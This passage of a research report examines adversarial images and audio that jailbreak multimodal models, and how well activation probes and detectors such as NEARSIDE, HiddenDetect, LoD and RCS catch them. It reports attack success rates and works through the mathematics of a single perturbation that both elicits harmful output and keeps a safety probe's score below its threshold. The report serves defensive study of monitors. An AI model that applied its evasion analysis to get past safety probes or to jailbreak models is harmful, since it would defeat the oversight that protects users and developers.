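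An attacker who knew about the defence did far better, succeeding on 68.2% of questions against one model with noise at 24 dB. The perturbation had to be much louder, at 10 dB on average, which is about a third of the speech's amplitude. So the noise defence mainly makes the attack audible, which helps little if nobody else is listening. The attack ran under a limited compute budget, so 68.2% may underestimate what an attacker with more compute could do.

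Adding noise as a defence has since looked weaker, even against attackers who don't account for it. Wang and colleagues optimized a single reusable perturbation for Qwen2-Audio, and adding noise lowered its success rate only from 92.3% to 91.4%, while smoothing the input lowered it to 56.7%. A reusable perturbation already has to work on many different recordings, which may be why the extra variation from noise affects it so little. Other defences intervene inside the model. *SPIRIT* (2025), for example, patches activations.

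### Success rates on current models

Fang and colleagues' comparison is the most useful because it includes Qwen3-Omni, a fairly recent open model, and tests older attacks alongside a new one. They had white-box access and a budget of ε = 0.1, and used two synthetic voices to turn 50 harmful requests into 100 recordings. The percentages are attack success rates, as judged by a model.

| Input | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | LLaMA-Omni |
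|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech, no attack | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| SpeechGuard attack | 42 | 49 | 34 |
| AdvWave, an attack from 2024 | 45 | 4 | 68 |
| New attack, all audio tokens | 87 | 65 | 71 |
| New attack, a quarter of the tokens at a time | 86 | 53 | 72 |
| Finished perturbation cut down to a quarter | 1 | 6 | 51 |

Qwen3-Omni refused every plain spoken request, so its safety training clearly covers speech, and the attack still succeeded on 87%. LLaMA-Omni complied with about half the requests without any attack, and its results say little about the power of optimization. (The researchers also used a different judge for it.)

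The last three rows concern where in a recording the attack's gradient is large. Fang and colleagues call the encoder's early frames audio tokens. They found that in Qwen3-Omni about 16% of these tokens carried 90% of the gradient energy (the sum of the squared derivatives). In the most favourable case, an attack on Qwen3-Omni that changed only a quarter of the tokens at each step succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 87% for one that changed them all. The same restriction lowered the success rate by 12 points on Qwen2.5-Omni, and by 6.5 points on Qwen3-Omni with a larger set of 200 requests.

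The quarter could also change from step to step, so the finished perturbation may cover more than a quarter of the recording. When the researchers optimized a perturbation in the ordinary way and then kept only its most important quarter, it lost almost all its effect on Qwen3-Omni. As in the frequency experiment, the attack worked when the perturbation was restricted during optimization, but not when it was restricted afterwards.

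The perturbations from the quarter-token attack were at 21 to 22 dB, far louder than SpeechGuard's. Peri and colleagues stopped the SpeechGuard attack at the first harmful reply, while Fang and colleagues continued the quarter-token attack until the model was very likely to begin its reply as intended. The difference in loudness therefore doesn't show that newer models are harder to attack quietly.

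Two other studies from 2026 broadly support this. Wang and colleagues optimized one perturbation for each of four open models and tested it on 104 new spoken requests. On average, it succeeded on 88.5% of them, compared with 17.8% for plain speech. They changed the spectrogram rather than the waveform, which gives an attacker slightly more freedom because some spectrograms don't match any real recording. Chen, Kim and colleagues used a separate waveform perturbation for each of 520 requests, with ε = 0.01, and raised the success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 0.8% to 76.7%. After checking the judge against human labels, they estimated the true rate at about 87%.

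Small differences between such figures mean very little. Plain harmful speech succeeded on Qwen2-Audio 0.8% of the time in one of these two studies and 19.2% in the other, although both took their requests from the same list. Results also depend on how success is measured. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the SpeechGuard attack always stopped Qwen3-Omni from opening with a refusal, but only 42% of its replies gave real help with the request.

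An attacker also doesn't need gradients to jailbreak these models. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a method that spells out harmful words letter by letter succeeded on 90.4% of requests, slightly more than the optimized sound. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that when attackers could only query the model, text jailbreaks read aloud by a synthetic voice often matched or beat attacks designed for audio. Gradients are more useful when a probe guards the model, because the attacker can also use them to try to lower the probe's score.

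### What is known about probes on audio

There is some theoretical reason to expect a text-trained probe to work on ordinary speech. Chen, Yu and colleagues prove that the probability of any given kind of output can differ by at most √(D/2) between typed requests and the same requests spoken aloud. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's activations for the two sets of requests, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

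The same inequality applies to any event that depends only on those activations, including a probe's alarm. If D were 0.02, the share of requests that a probe flags could differ by at most 10 percentage points between the typed and spoken versions. At D = 2 the limit is 100 points, so any difference is possible. The researchers' estimates show that D can fall below 2, which is a weak guarantee.

The argument does not apply to optimized recordings because it compares ordinary speech with text. An attacker can optimize a recording to move the activations to values that ordinary speech never produces.

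A search found no direct test of an activation probe on gradient-optimized audio. Published detection scores for audio, such as those for the OMNIGUARD classifier, come mostly from clean or synthetic speech. Even when these scores are high, the joint success rate under attack could be high or low.

In the nearest experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues removed frequency bands from a perturbation and measured how far each removal moved the activations, averaged over the audio positions. Larger movements went with a greater chance that the attack would fail, even after the researchers adjusted for the energy in each band. This association was stronger at layer 30 of 32 (coefficient 0.93) than at the entrance to the language model (0.63). Late activations may therefore hold more information about whether an attack is working, though the researchers warn that they have not shown a causal link.

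Even a strong link would not establish how the probe responds, because the experiment measured only how far activations moved, and a linear probe's score also depends on direction. If an activation moves by Δh, the score changes by w·Δh, where w is the probe's weight vector. A small movement along w can therefore push the score across the threshold, while a much larger one at right angles to w leaves it unchanged.

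The evidence from Wang and colleagues is a two-dimensional plot of Qwen2-Audio's final-layer activations rather than a measurement. Harmless and harmful speech formed separate groups, and the optimized recordings formed a tight cluster away from the unoptimized harmful ones. This suggests that a probe trained on harmful speech might miss the optimized recordings. But the harmless clips were people reading books aloud and the harmful ones came from a speech synthesizer, so the harmless and harmful groups may differ in voice more than in harmfulness. The optimized recordings all shared one perturbation that pushed the model towards the same opening words, so they would probably have clustered together whether or not a probe could detect them.

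## What probes register when an adversarial image was not built to avoid them

Most of the attacks described so far were detector-unaware, meaning that the attackers optimized an image or recording only for harmful output and ignored any probe. Even a good probe may miss such attacks. Nothing in the optimization deliberately lowers the probe's score, but an image that stops a model from refusing has to change the model's activations, and this may also change the score. Published detection rates are often very high, but what we can infer from them about a text-trained probe depends first on where the harmful request was.

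### Where the harmful request is

In many tests, the attacker types the request in plain words and adds an adversarial image to keep the model from refusing. Qi and colleagues tested their image this way, with 40 typed harmful instructions. A text-trained probe then receives the kind of input it was trained on, plus some image positions. It may flag the request because of the typed words alone, in which case a high detection rate is almost no evidence that the probe works on images.

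The attacker can also put the request in an image or in speech. FigStep, a widely used attack, writes the harmful topic in the image, and the typed text is only an instruction to fill in a list. A probe can respond to the topic only if the model has recognized those words and their meaning has reached the layer and position where the probe is attached. The same is true of a spoken request.

Some adversarial images steer the output without any readable harmful request. Carlini and colleagues optimized images to make models produce a chosen toxic phrase, even when the user's text doesn't ask for it. A probe that scores only the request has no harmful words to detect, though it could still respond if the activations just before the reply already reflect what the model is about to write. Detection is easier for a probe that also scores the reply, since the harmful content eventually appears there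 as ordinary text.

Comparing the adversarial image with an ordinary one, while keeping the typed text the same, separates these possibilities. Let t be the text, v an ordinary picture and δ the perturbation. The image's effect on the probe's score is

Δs = s(v + δ, t) − s(v, t)

Suppose t is a harmful request. If the score is high with both pictures, the probe is probably responding to the typed words and the attack has not affected it. If the score is high with the ordinary picture and low with the adversarial one, the attack has lowered the score even though it was not designed to. If the score is higher with the adversarial picture, the probe is responding to something about the attack itself. Repeating the comparison with a harmless t, and with random noise in place of δ, would show whether the probe is detecting harm or just an odd-looking picture.

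### The same query with two pictures

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, built RADAR, a dataset of 4,000 samples that each pair one query with an ordinary photograph and an adversarial version of it. They used white-box access to LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 to make adversarial images intended to elicit harmful output. They kept a sample only if two judge models agreed that the reply was harmless with the ordinary photograph and harmful with the adversarial one, so every adversarial image in RADAR is a successful attack.

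Their detector, NEARSIDE, uses a single vector. For each training pair, the researchers took the activations at the last input token in the last layer and subtracted the ordinary version from the adversarial one. The average of these differences is what they call the attacking direction:

D = average of (h_adv − h_ord)

NEARSIDE measures how far a new input's activation extends along D and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold halfway between the averages for the two kinds of training image. With 500 training pairs per model, it classified 83.1% of inputs correctly on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

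The typed words are the same in both halves of each pair, so the image must have produced this result by changing the activations at the end of the input. This is good evidence that attacks not built to avoid a detector can be detected in principle, at least on two models from 2023.

The researchers calculated D from adversarial images, so NEARSIDE's performance doesn't show that a text-trained probe would detect such images. If a linear text-trained probe with weight vector w is attached at the same layer and position, its average score across the training pairs changes by exactly w·D when the adversarial picture replaces the ordinary one. This number could be close to zero however well NEARSIDE performs, because two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64. Anyone with both vectors could easily calculate w·D, but none of the studies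 described here reports it.

It is also unclear what D represents. All the adversarial images in RADAR were both perturbed and successful, so D could reflect the model's readiness to comply or just the unusual image features that optimization produces. Testing NEARSIDE on the samples that Huang and colleagues discarded because the attack failed would help distinguish these explanations. If it flagged those images just as often, it would be detecting the perturbation rather than the jailbreak.

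### What happens to the refusal signal inside the model

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a model's activations point towards a refusal at each layer. It uses about twenty words associated with refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". At every layer, it converts the activation at the last input position into scores over the model's vocabulary, as the model itself does after its final layer. It then calculates the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word.

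Plainly worded harmful requests gave a strong signal, with or without a matching picture. Jailbreaks gave a weaker one that peaked in later layers, and the peak came even later when the jailbreak included a picture. The paper reports a strong correlation between later peaks and higher attack success but gives no coefficient.

Stable Diffusion generated the pictures in this analysis to illustrate the requests, and they were not optimized by gradient descent. The wider tests also used pictures of written words. The delay therefore mainly concerns requests whose meaning the model has to piece together from text and image. An optimized perturbation might cause a similar delay, but it could also work completely differently.

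If the delay is general, a developer who attaches a probe at the layer that works best on typed text may be reading image inputs too early. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the choice of layer matters using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They chose layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6.

| Layers used | FigStep requests as typed text | FigStep requests in pictures |
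|---|---|---|
| The chosen layers | 0.925 | 0.830 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 |
| All except the chosen layers | 0.630 | 0.502 |

The wrong layers still gave some information about typed requests but none about requests in pictures. These layers also seem to influence the model's behaviour, since scaling up their weights by 20% made LLaVA refuse 49 harmless but suspicious-sounding queries instead of 33.

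HiddenDetect detects jailbreaks by measuring the model's tendency to refuse, but a successful jailbreak is by definition an input the model doesn't refuse. The signal is therefore likely to be weakest for the attacks that matter most. A harmfulness probe may do better if the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

The most informative measurement on images that were actually optimized comes from *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They fitted one linear probe at each layer, of the same form as the probe described at the start of this report. They trained the probes without any attacks, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests, each paired with a synthetic picture of a matching scene. On new inputs without attacks, the probes were more than 90% accurate from about the fourth layer onwards.

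The researchers then ran five attacks, including two that used gradients, and plotted the average probability of harm that the probes assigned at each layer. The attacked inputs generally scored below unmodified harmful ones, even though the attacks were not designed to lower the probes' scores, but they still scored clearly above harmless ones. Because these are averages, an individual attack could still score as low as a harmless question.

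A 2026 study of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 is more relevant to text-trained probes. It found that directions taken from harmful text could restore refusal on risky image-text inputs that the models had not refused. This suggests that the models handle harm in text and in images in partly the same way.

This experiment is encouraging because it shows that the direction keeps its meaning across text and images. But the researchers used the direction to intervene, while a probe only measures how much of it an input produces. If these inputs had produced enough of it on their own, the models would presumably have refused them, which suggests that risky images may not activate the direction strongly enough. A text-trained probe that measured the same direction might therefore have given them low scores.

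### Near-perfect scores and what they depend on

Liang and colleagues combined the outputs of their layer probes into one vector per input, then trained an autoencoder, a small network, to compress and reconstruct the vectors of 320 harmless inputs. The complete system, LoD, flags an input when the autoencoder reconstructs its vector badly. The idea is that an attack produces an unusual pattern across layers even when no single probe's score is alarming.

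The two gradient-based attacks in their tests were VAJM (the image attack of Qi and colleagues) and UMK (a white-box attack from 2024). The table gives AUROC for LoD and HiddenDetect on the same inputs. Each cell has two values because the researchers ran the test twice, first with harmless inputs from SEED-Bench and then with harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2. Both are benchmarks of questions about pictures.

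| Model and attack | HiddenDetect | LoD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, VAJM | 0.99 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6, UMK | 0.93 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VAJM | 0.74 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, UMK | 0.53 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| CogVLM, VAJM | 0.98 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| CogVLM, UMK | 0.97 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.99 |

LoD's results look almost too good, and the HiddenDetect column suggests one reason for caution. On Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect's AUROC against UMK rose from 0.53 to 0.73 when only the harmless inputs changed. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two particular sets of inputs, so the choice of harmless inputs can matter as much as the attack.

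In LoD's tests, the harmless inputs and the attacks differed in many ways. The harmless inputs were questions about what a picture shows, while the attacks started from typed requests for harmful help, so a detector that used only the typed text might do very well. The comparison with unmodified harmful requests shows that the attacks changed the probes' scores, but the AUROC alone doesn't show how much of the detection depends on the images.

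*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deliberately simple detector can identify jailbreaks without having seen any harmful inputs. The detector scores each new input by how far LLaVA's activations are from those for 414 harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2. On a common test with three collections of jailbreaks, it reached an AUROC of 99.4%, higher than the specialized detectors it was compared with, which means that unfamiliarity and harmfulness nearly coincided in that test.

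JailDAM is an existing detector that learns only from harmless examples. On the usual kind of test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were harmful. This fell to 57% when the test also included harmless medical images with questions and ordinary typed instructions. On average, the medical inputs scored as slightly more suspicious than the attacks. LoD's autoencoder also learns only from harmless examples, so it could have the same weakness. However, its underlying probes were trained on harmful requests, and it performed well after one change of benchmark.

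The same objection applies in reverse to text-trained probes. Such a probe may give an image attack a low score because the activations are unlike any in its training data, and there is no particular reason to expect w to separate harmful from harmless inputs there. Unfamiliar activations can therefore produce a high or a low score regardless of whether the input is harmful.

### A harder test with 200 optimized images

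Hua and colleagues designed a detector, RCS, to tell unfamiliar inputs from harmful ones. It takes the activation at the last input token in a middle layer and uses a small trained network to compress it from 4,096 numbers to 256. It then compares how far the result is from known harmless examples with how far it is from known harmful ones, so an input far from both does not automatically count as an attack.

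Their test set was more varied than those above. Its 1,000 harmless inputs were 450 questions about photographs taken by blind people and 550 pieces of typed text. Its 900 harmful inputs were 550 typed requests, 150 FigStep pictures and 200 inputs with images made by Qi and colleagues' method. The training data contained no optimized images. On LLaVA-1.6, the better of two versions of RCS reached an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 90.1% for HiddenDetect.

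The paper gives no separate figure for the 200 optimized images, which make up only 22% of the harmful inputs. But the overall figures limit how badly RCS can have done on them. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each group of harmful inputs, weighted by the group's size. If a is the value for the optimized images and b the value for everything else, then

0.986 = (200a + 700b) / 900

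Since b cannot exceed 1, a must be at least 0.937. The detection rate has a similar lower limit. RCS flagged 97.2% of all harmful inputs, so it missed about 25. Even if all the misses were among the 200 optimized images, RCS flagged at least 87% of those images.

RCS detected most of these images without training on any like them. Its training data did include 550 jailbreaks with pictures, taken from other attack families, as well as 450 harmful typed prompts. The test does not include the same requests with ordinary pictures, so the typed words may again account for some of the detections.

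The researchers chose the layer using only typed text, namely 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. The layers that best separated these pairs were also among the best on the mixed test set (the correlation was above 0.8). This suggests that text can guide the choice of layer reasonably well, which is in some tension with the delay that Jiang and colleagues found. But more than half of the mixed test set was typed text, so the result may not hold for pictures alone.

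A detector's accuracy also depends on how it combines token positions. When Hua and colleagues averaged the activations over all input tokens instead of using only the last one, the AUROC on LLaVA at the same layer fell from 98.6% to 73.8%. Averaging over the last five tokens gave 92.5%. They think the many tokens irrelevant to safety dilute the signal. For a linear probe, averaging activations is equivalent to averaging scores, the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues considered. A picture adds hundreds of positions to that average, so an averaging probe could miss an attack that a last-token probe would catch.

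OMNIGUARD classifies prompts as harmful or harmless from a multimodal model's internal representations, with a reported accuracy of 88.31% on images and 93.09% on audio. These figures suggest that activations carry usable information about harm in both kinds of input. The audio figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles adversarially optimized recordings, though, because it comes mostly from clean or synthetic speech.

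### When the ranking is right and the threshold is wrong

AUROC and similar measures summarize a probe's performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, usually before any attacks arrive. If images raise or lower all the scores together, a probe can still rank inputs perfectly but be useless at its old threshold.

Changing only the threshold of SALLIE, another detector, raised its F1 score for visual inputs on Phi-3.5 from 0.50 to 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags). If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, an F1 of 0.50 would mean that the detector missed at least a third of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so the scores must already have separated harmful from harmless inputs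 almost perfectly.

RCS shows a milder version of the same problem. Hua and colleagues set the threshold on part of their training data and then applied it to new sources. On LLaVA, the detector with an AUROC of 98.6% flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs, and on Qwen2.5-VL, a detector with an AUROC of 98.1% flagged 24.2%. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so these rates are more than a hundred times what a developer might accept. Hua and colleagues point out that an operator could choose a stricter threshold, but that would also catch fewer attacks, and they don't report how many fewer.

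An operator can easily restore a chosen false positive rate by recalibrating the probe, without changing its weights, using only harmless pictures and recordings, which are plentiful. Whether the recalibrated probe still catches attacks depends on how far apart the harmful and harmless scores are.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, attacked inputs scored between harmful and harmless ones, so a threshold placed near the harmful scores would miss many of them. When the researchers removed the autoencoder and flagged an input if any layer's probe exceeded its own threshold, the average AUROC over the five attacks fell from nearly 1 to between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the model. This version is closer to a simple probe than the full system is, so its results are probably a better guide to how such a probe would perform.

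### Training data and failed attacks

None of these detectors learned only from typed text, although typed text was part of the training data for some of them.

| Detector | What its developers fitted it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, by Jiang and colleagues | Refusal words from replies to harmful image-text prompts; 12 example prompts, most with pictures, to choose layers | AUROC 0.53 to 0.99 on two gradient-based attacks |
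| RCS, by Hua and colleagues | Typed text, harmless pictures with text, and 550 jailbreaks with pictures | AUROC 98.6% on a mixed test set (LLaVA) |
| LoD, by Liang and colleagues | Harmful and harmless typed requests with synthetic pictures | AUROC 0.97 to 1.00 on two gradient-based attacks |
| NEARSIDE, by Huang and colleagues | Pairs of ordinary and adversarial images with the same text | Accuracy 83.1% (LLaVA) and 93.5% (MiniGPT-4) |
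| OMNIGUARD | Images, and synthetic speech for audio | Accuracy 88.31% on images and 93.09% on audio |

LoD's layer probes are the closest to text-trained ones, because the harmful content in their training data was in the typed words and the pictures only illustrated it. But these probes were trained on activations that a picture had already influenced, which may have taught them to ignore irrelevant variation between images. A probe trained only on text has not been exposed to that variation. The detection rates in the table therefore show that the activations often contain the information a probe needs, but they are only weak evidence that a text-trained probe would find it.

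The tests also differ in what they count as an attack. RADAR contains only images that produced harmful output. The positives in LoD's main tests are harmful requests to which the researchers applied an attack, and RCS's are the harmful prompts in its test set. Hua and colleagues mention that Qwen2.5-VL refused most of the prompts with optimized images. When RCS flags a refused prompt, the test counts it as a correct detection even though the attack failed.

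Including refused attacks in the detection rate probably makes detectors look better than they are, because a model that is about to refuse is likely to have activations like those for an ordinary harmful request. Suppose a model refuses 160 of 200 attacked prompts, and a detector flags all 160 but only 20 of the 40 that succeed. Its detection rate is 90%, but it misses half of the successful attacks. The joint success rate, the share of all attacks that both succeed against the model and evade the detector, is therefore 10%. The published results for RCS and LoD don't include a separate detection rate for successful attacks.

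## When harmful output and a quiet probe are compatible

Nobody designed the images in those tests to keep a probe's score low. A developer also needs to know whether any image can elicit harmful output while keeping the score below the threshold. Anyone with the model and the probe can partly answer this by calculating derivatives, without having to find such an image.

### How far a picture can move the score

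Take a harmful request with an ordinary picture, and let the margin m be the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the score with respect to pixel value i. The limit on the attacker's objective described earlier applies to the score too. To first order, no change within the budget can move it by more than

ε · Σ|gᵢ|

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives a general version of this rule that also covers other measures of the size of a change. If the rule gives a value smaller than m, no picture within the budget can silence the probe, as far as the approximation holds.

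Suppose the average absolute derivative of the score over the 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 picture is 0.003 (a figure chosen only for illustration) and ε is 4/255. The score can then move by up to 338,688 × 0.003 × 4/255, or about 16. A margin of 4, which corresponds to a 98% probability of harm if the score is in log-odds and the threshold is at 50%, is therefore too small to guarantee that the score stays above the threshold. It would be large enough only for ε below about 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit picture can store.

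A developer cannot increase the safe budget m / Σ|gᵢ| by scaling up the probe's scores. Multiplying the probe's weights by ten also multiplies the margin m and every derivative gᵢ by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

Larger pictures probably allow larger shifts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in newly initialized networks the sum of the absolute derivatives grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments with image classifiers, this growth persisted after training, although stronger regularization weakened it. If the same rule held for a guarded model, doubling a picture's width and height would double the possible shift from 16 to 32.

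This bound covers only one of the attacker's two goals. The changes that would silence the probe might also spoil the harmful answer.

### Two demands on one picture

Let g₁ hold the derivatives of the objective for harmful output, and let a be the gain the attacker needs. Let g₂ hold the derivatives of the probe's score with their signs reversed, and let b be the drop the attacker needs. To first order, a perturbation δ does both jobs if g₁·δ ≥ a and g₂·δ ≥ b. The two demands are incompatible within ε exactly when some weights λ, μ ≥ 0 satisfy

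λa + μb > ε · Σ|λg₁ᵢ + μg₂ᵢ|

Such weights rule out a solution. If some δ satisfied both inequalities, we could multiply the first by λ and the second by μ and add them, so δ would move the weighted sum by at least λa + μb. But the margin bound applies to the weighted sum too, so no perturbation within the budget can move it by more than the right-hand side.

The converse is a standard result about convex sets. The pairs of gain and drop that are possible within the budget form a convex region. If no pair in this region meets both demands, a straight line with coefficients λ and μ separates the region from the pairs that do.

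Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with ε = 1, a = b = 2, g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Either demand can be met alone, because the largest possible gain is 4 and the largest possible drop is 3, but they can't be met together. With λ = 2 and μ = 3, the weighted sum of the gradients is (0, 5), so the weighted sum of the gain and the drop is at most 5, while meeting both demands requires 10. Raising the first pixel value makes harmful output more likely but also raises the probe's score. Raising the second makes harmful output more likely and lowers the score, but not by enough to meet both demands.

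Adding a third value that behaves like the second gives g₁ = (3, 1, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1, 1). The perturbation (0, 1, 1) now produces a gain of 2 and a drop of 2, which is just enough to meet both demands. The gradients conflict over the first value as strongly as before, but the perturbation can leave that value alone and change only the other two. The gradients still point largely against each other, with a cosine of −0.49 compared with −0.71 for two values. A developer therefore can't conclude from a negative cosine that the demands are incompatible.

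Real pictures have hundreds of thousands of values. If the signs of the two gradients were unrelated, they would agree on about half of the values in a LLaVA-1.5 picture. With the figures above, changing only those values could lower the score by about 8, twice the margin, while also making harmful output more likely. The signs are probably related, because a good probe's score rises with harmful content, so they probably agree on less than half. But they would have to disagree on most of the values to protect the probe.

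Compatibility also depends on the budget. In the example with two values, the demands become compatible at ε = 2. Under the linear approximation, two demands that are each achievable alone stay incompatible at every budget only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This is very unlikely in a space of 338,688 dimensions unless the output and the score depend on the picture through the same internal quantity.

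Experiments on other tasks also suggest that one input can satisfy many constraints at once. *Multi-attacks* (2023) found that a single perturbation could change an image classifier's decisions on many pictures, and that the number of pictures grew with resolution. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports that controlling one token's activations was enough to dictate up to about 100 tokens of a language model's output. A probe that scores every token of the reply adds inequalities that the image must satisfy, but an image that fills 576 positions offers a lot of control. Neither study included a probe, and the second set activations directly, as a soft prompt does, so its results may overstate what pixels can achieve.

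### Where the linear calculation fails

The derivatives describe the model at a single image and change as the pixels change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of realistic size, although the first-order term dominated in their experiments with classifiers. A deep language model behind an image encoder could well be less regular than those classifiers. The successful adversarial images that Lin and colleagues tested stopped working after very small further changes, which suggests that the output can be a sharply curved function of the pixels.

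This can mislead a developer, since two demands that look compatible at the original picture may conflict further away, and vice versa. The calculation also applies to only one starting picture. An attacker who is also the user can start from any picture, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them.

### Whether the model needs what the probe measures

Counting pixels leaves out what matters most, which is how the probe's score relates to the process that produces the answer. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let F be the objective for harmful output and suppose that

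F(x) = k · s(x) + r(x)

where s is the probe's score and r is the influence of everything else. To lower the score by b and still gain a, the attacker needs r to rise by a + kb.

| Role of the feature that the probe measures | Value of k | Effect of silencing the probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs it to answer harmfully | Positive | The harmful answer gets worse unless r makes up for it |
| It only accompanies harmful requests | Zero | No effect on the answer |
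| It makes the model refuse | Negative | Harmful output becomes more likely |

On the first view, the probe measures something that the model must use to answer. The argument is that a model can't explain how to make a weapon without representing what the weapon is and what it does, so an input that erases this information also prevents the model from giving the answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers, a defence that relies on a related idea by redirecting the internal representations that lead to harmful output. Circuit breakers stopped nearly all the images made by Rando and colleagues, which is some support for the idea, but those images were not designed to evade this defence.

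Even if this view is right, the two demands can still be compatible. In the simple model, the required value of r rises from a to a + kb, which rules out success only if r can't rise that far.

On the second view, the probe measures a by-product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons why an accurate probe may not have found anything the model uses. For example, the probe may respond to a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest, or later layers may ignore the information. A probe trained on text could respond largely to the vocabulary of harmful requests. An image could then change this signal without affecting the model's ability to answer.

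The third row of the table gets less attention, but it may be the most worrying for a developer. A model trained to refuse must somehow register that a request is harmful. If the probe measures the same signal, an attack that weakens that signal makes the probe less likely to flag the request and the model less likely to refuse.

### Evidence on the three possibilities

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found some support for the third possibility. In three open text models, they calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and a refusal direction from those at the last token before the reply. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.1). Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them. The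 effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2, so the link between representing harm and refusing seems to vary between models.

The same study shows that a model can comply while the harmfulness signal stays high. Optimized text suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but often not the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 harmful examples made them comply with harmful requests but hardly changed the harmfulness signal. These results favor probes that measure harmfulness rather than refusal, as long as the attacker has no reason to lower the probe's score.

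Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests. Depending on the model, it caught 91% to 100% of successful jailbreaks that used optimized suffixes, but only 42% to 75% of those that used persuasive rewording. Nobody had optimized the persuasive prompts against the detector, so a model can comply with an ordinary text prompt that gets a low harmfulness score. But the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these replies may not have been harmful.

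In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues found the weights that mattered most for writing harmful replies but little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These were about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful compliance under jailbreaks fell sharply. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

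Recognizing harm and producing it therefore seem to depend largely on different weights, which favours the second view for any probe that measures recognition. But an attacker needs the opposite separation, in which the model produces harmful output while the signs of recognition are weak. Orgad and colleagues showed that refusal and harmful generation could each be impaired without the other. That is similar but not the same, because a model can recognize harm without refusing.

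Their results also give some support to the first view. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. If a probe could measure the activity of these shared weights, silencing the probe might also spoil the harmful answer. The researchers claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful replies in the models they tested, not that they make up the whole mechanism.

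Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses what a probe measures in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and studied a probe for truth in the model. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, they compared the 200 features that weighed most in the probe with the 200 that most affected the answer. Only 22 features were in both groups.

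They then removed features from the activations. Removing features important to both the probe and the answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets important only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared ones. On data not used to choose the features, the gap in changed answers was smaller, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

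So a probe's reading can change a lot with little effect on what the model does, as the second view predicts. However, the probe's direction as a whole did influence the answers. The experiment also used one-word factual answers, which are very different from a page of harmful instructions, and it edited activations directly instead of searching for an input that would change them.

A direction known to drive a model's behaviour may not make a good probe. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that a refusal direction of the kind researchers use to steer models told harmful prompts from harmless ones at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.55 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 on Qwen3-8B. A probe built from 50 features that had passed removal tests reached 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, which is better but still far too low to rely on.

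*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes the basic test that could decide between the views, which is to remove a property from a model's activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In that study, high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information. A version for harmfulness probes would remove the direction w while a jailbroken model answers harmful requests, and check whether the answers are still useful. Removing a random direction of similar size, and checking performance on harmless tasks, would show whether any damage was specific.

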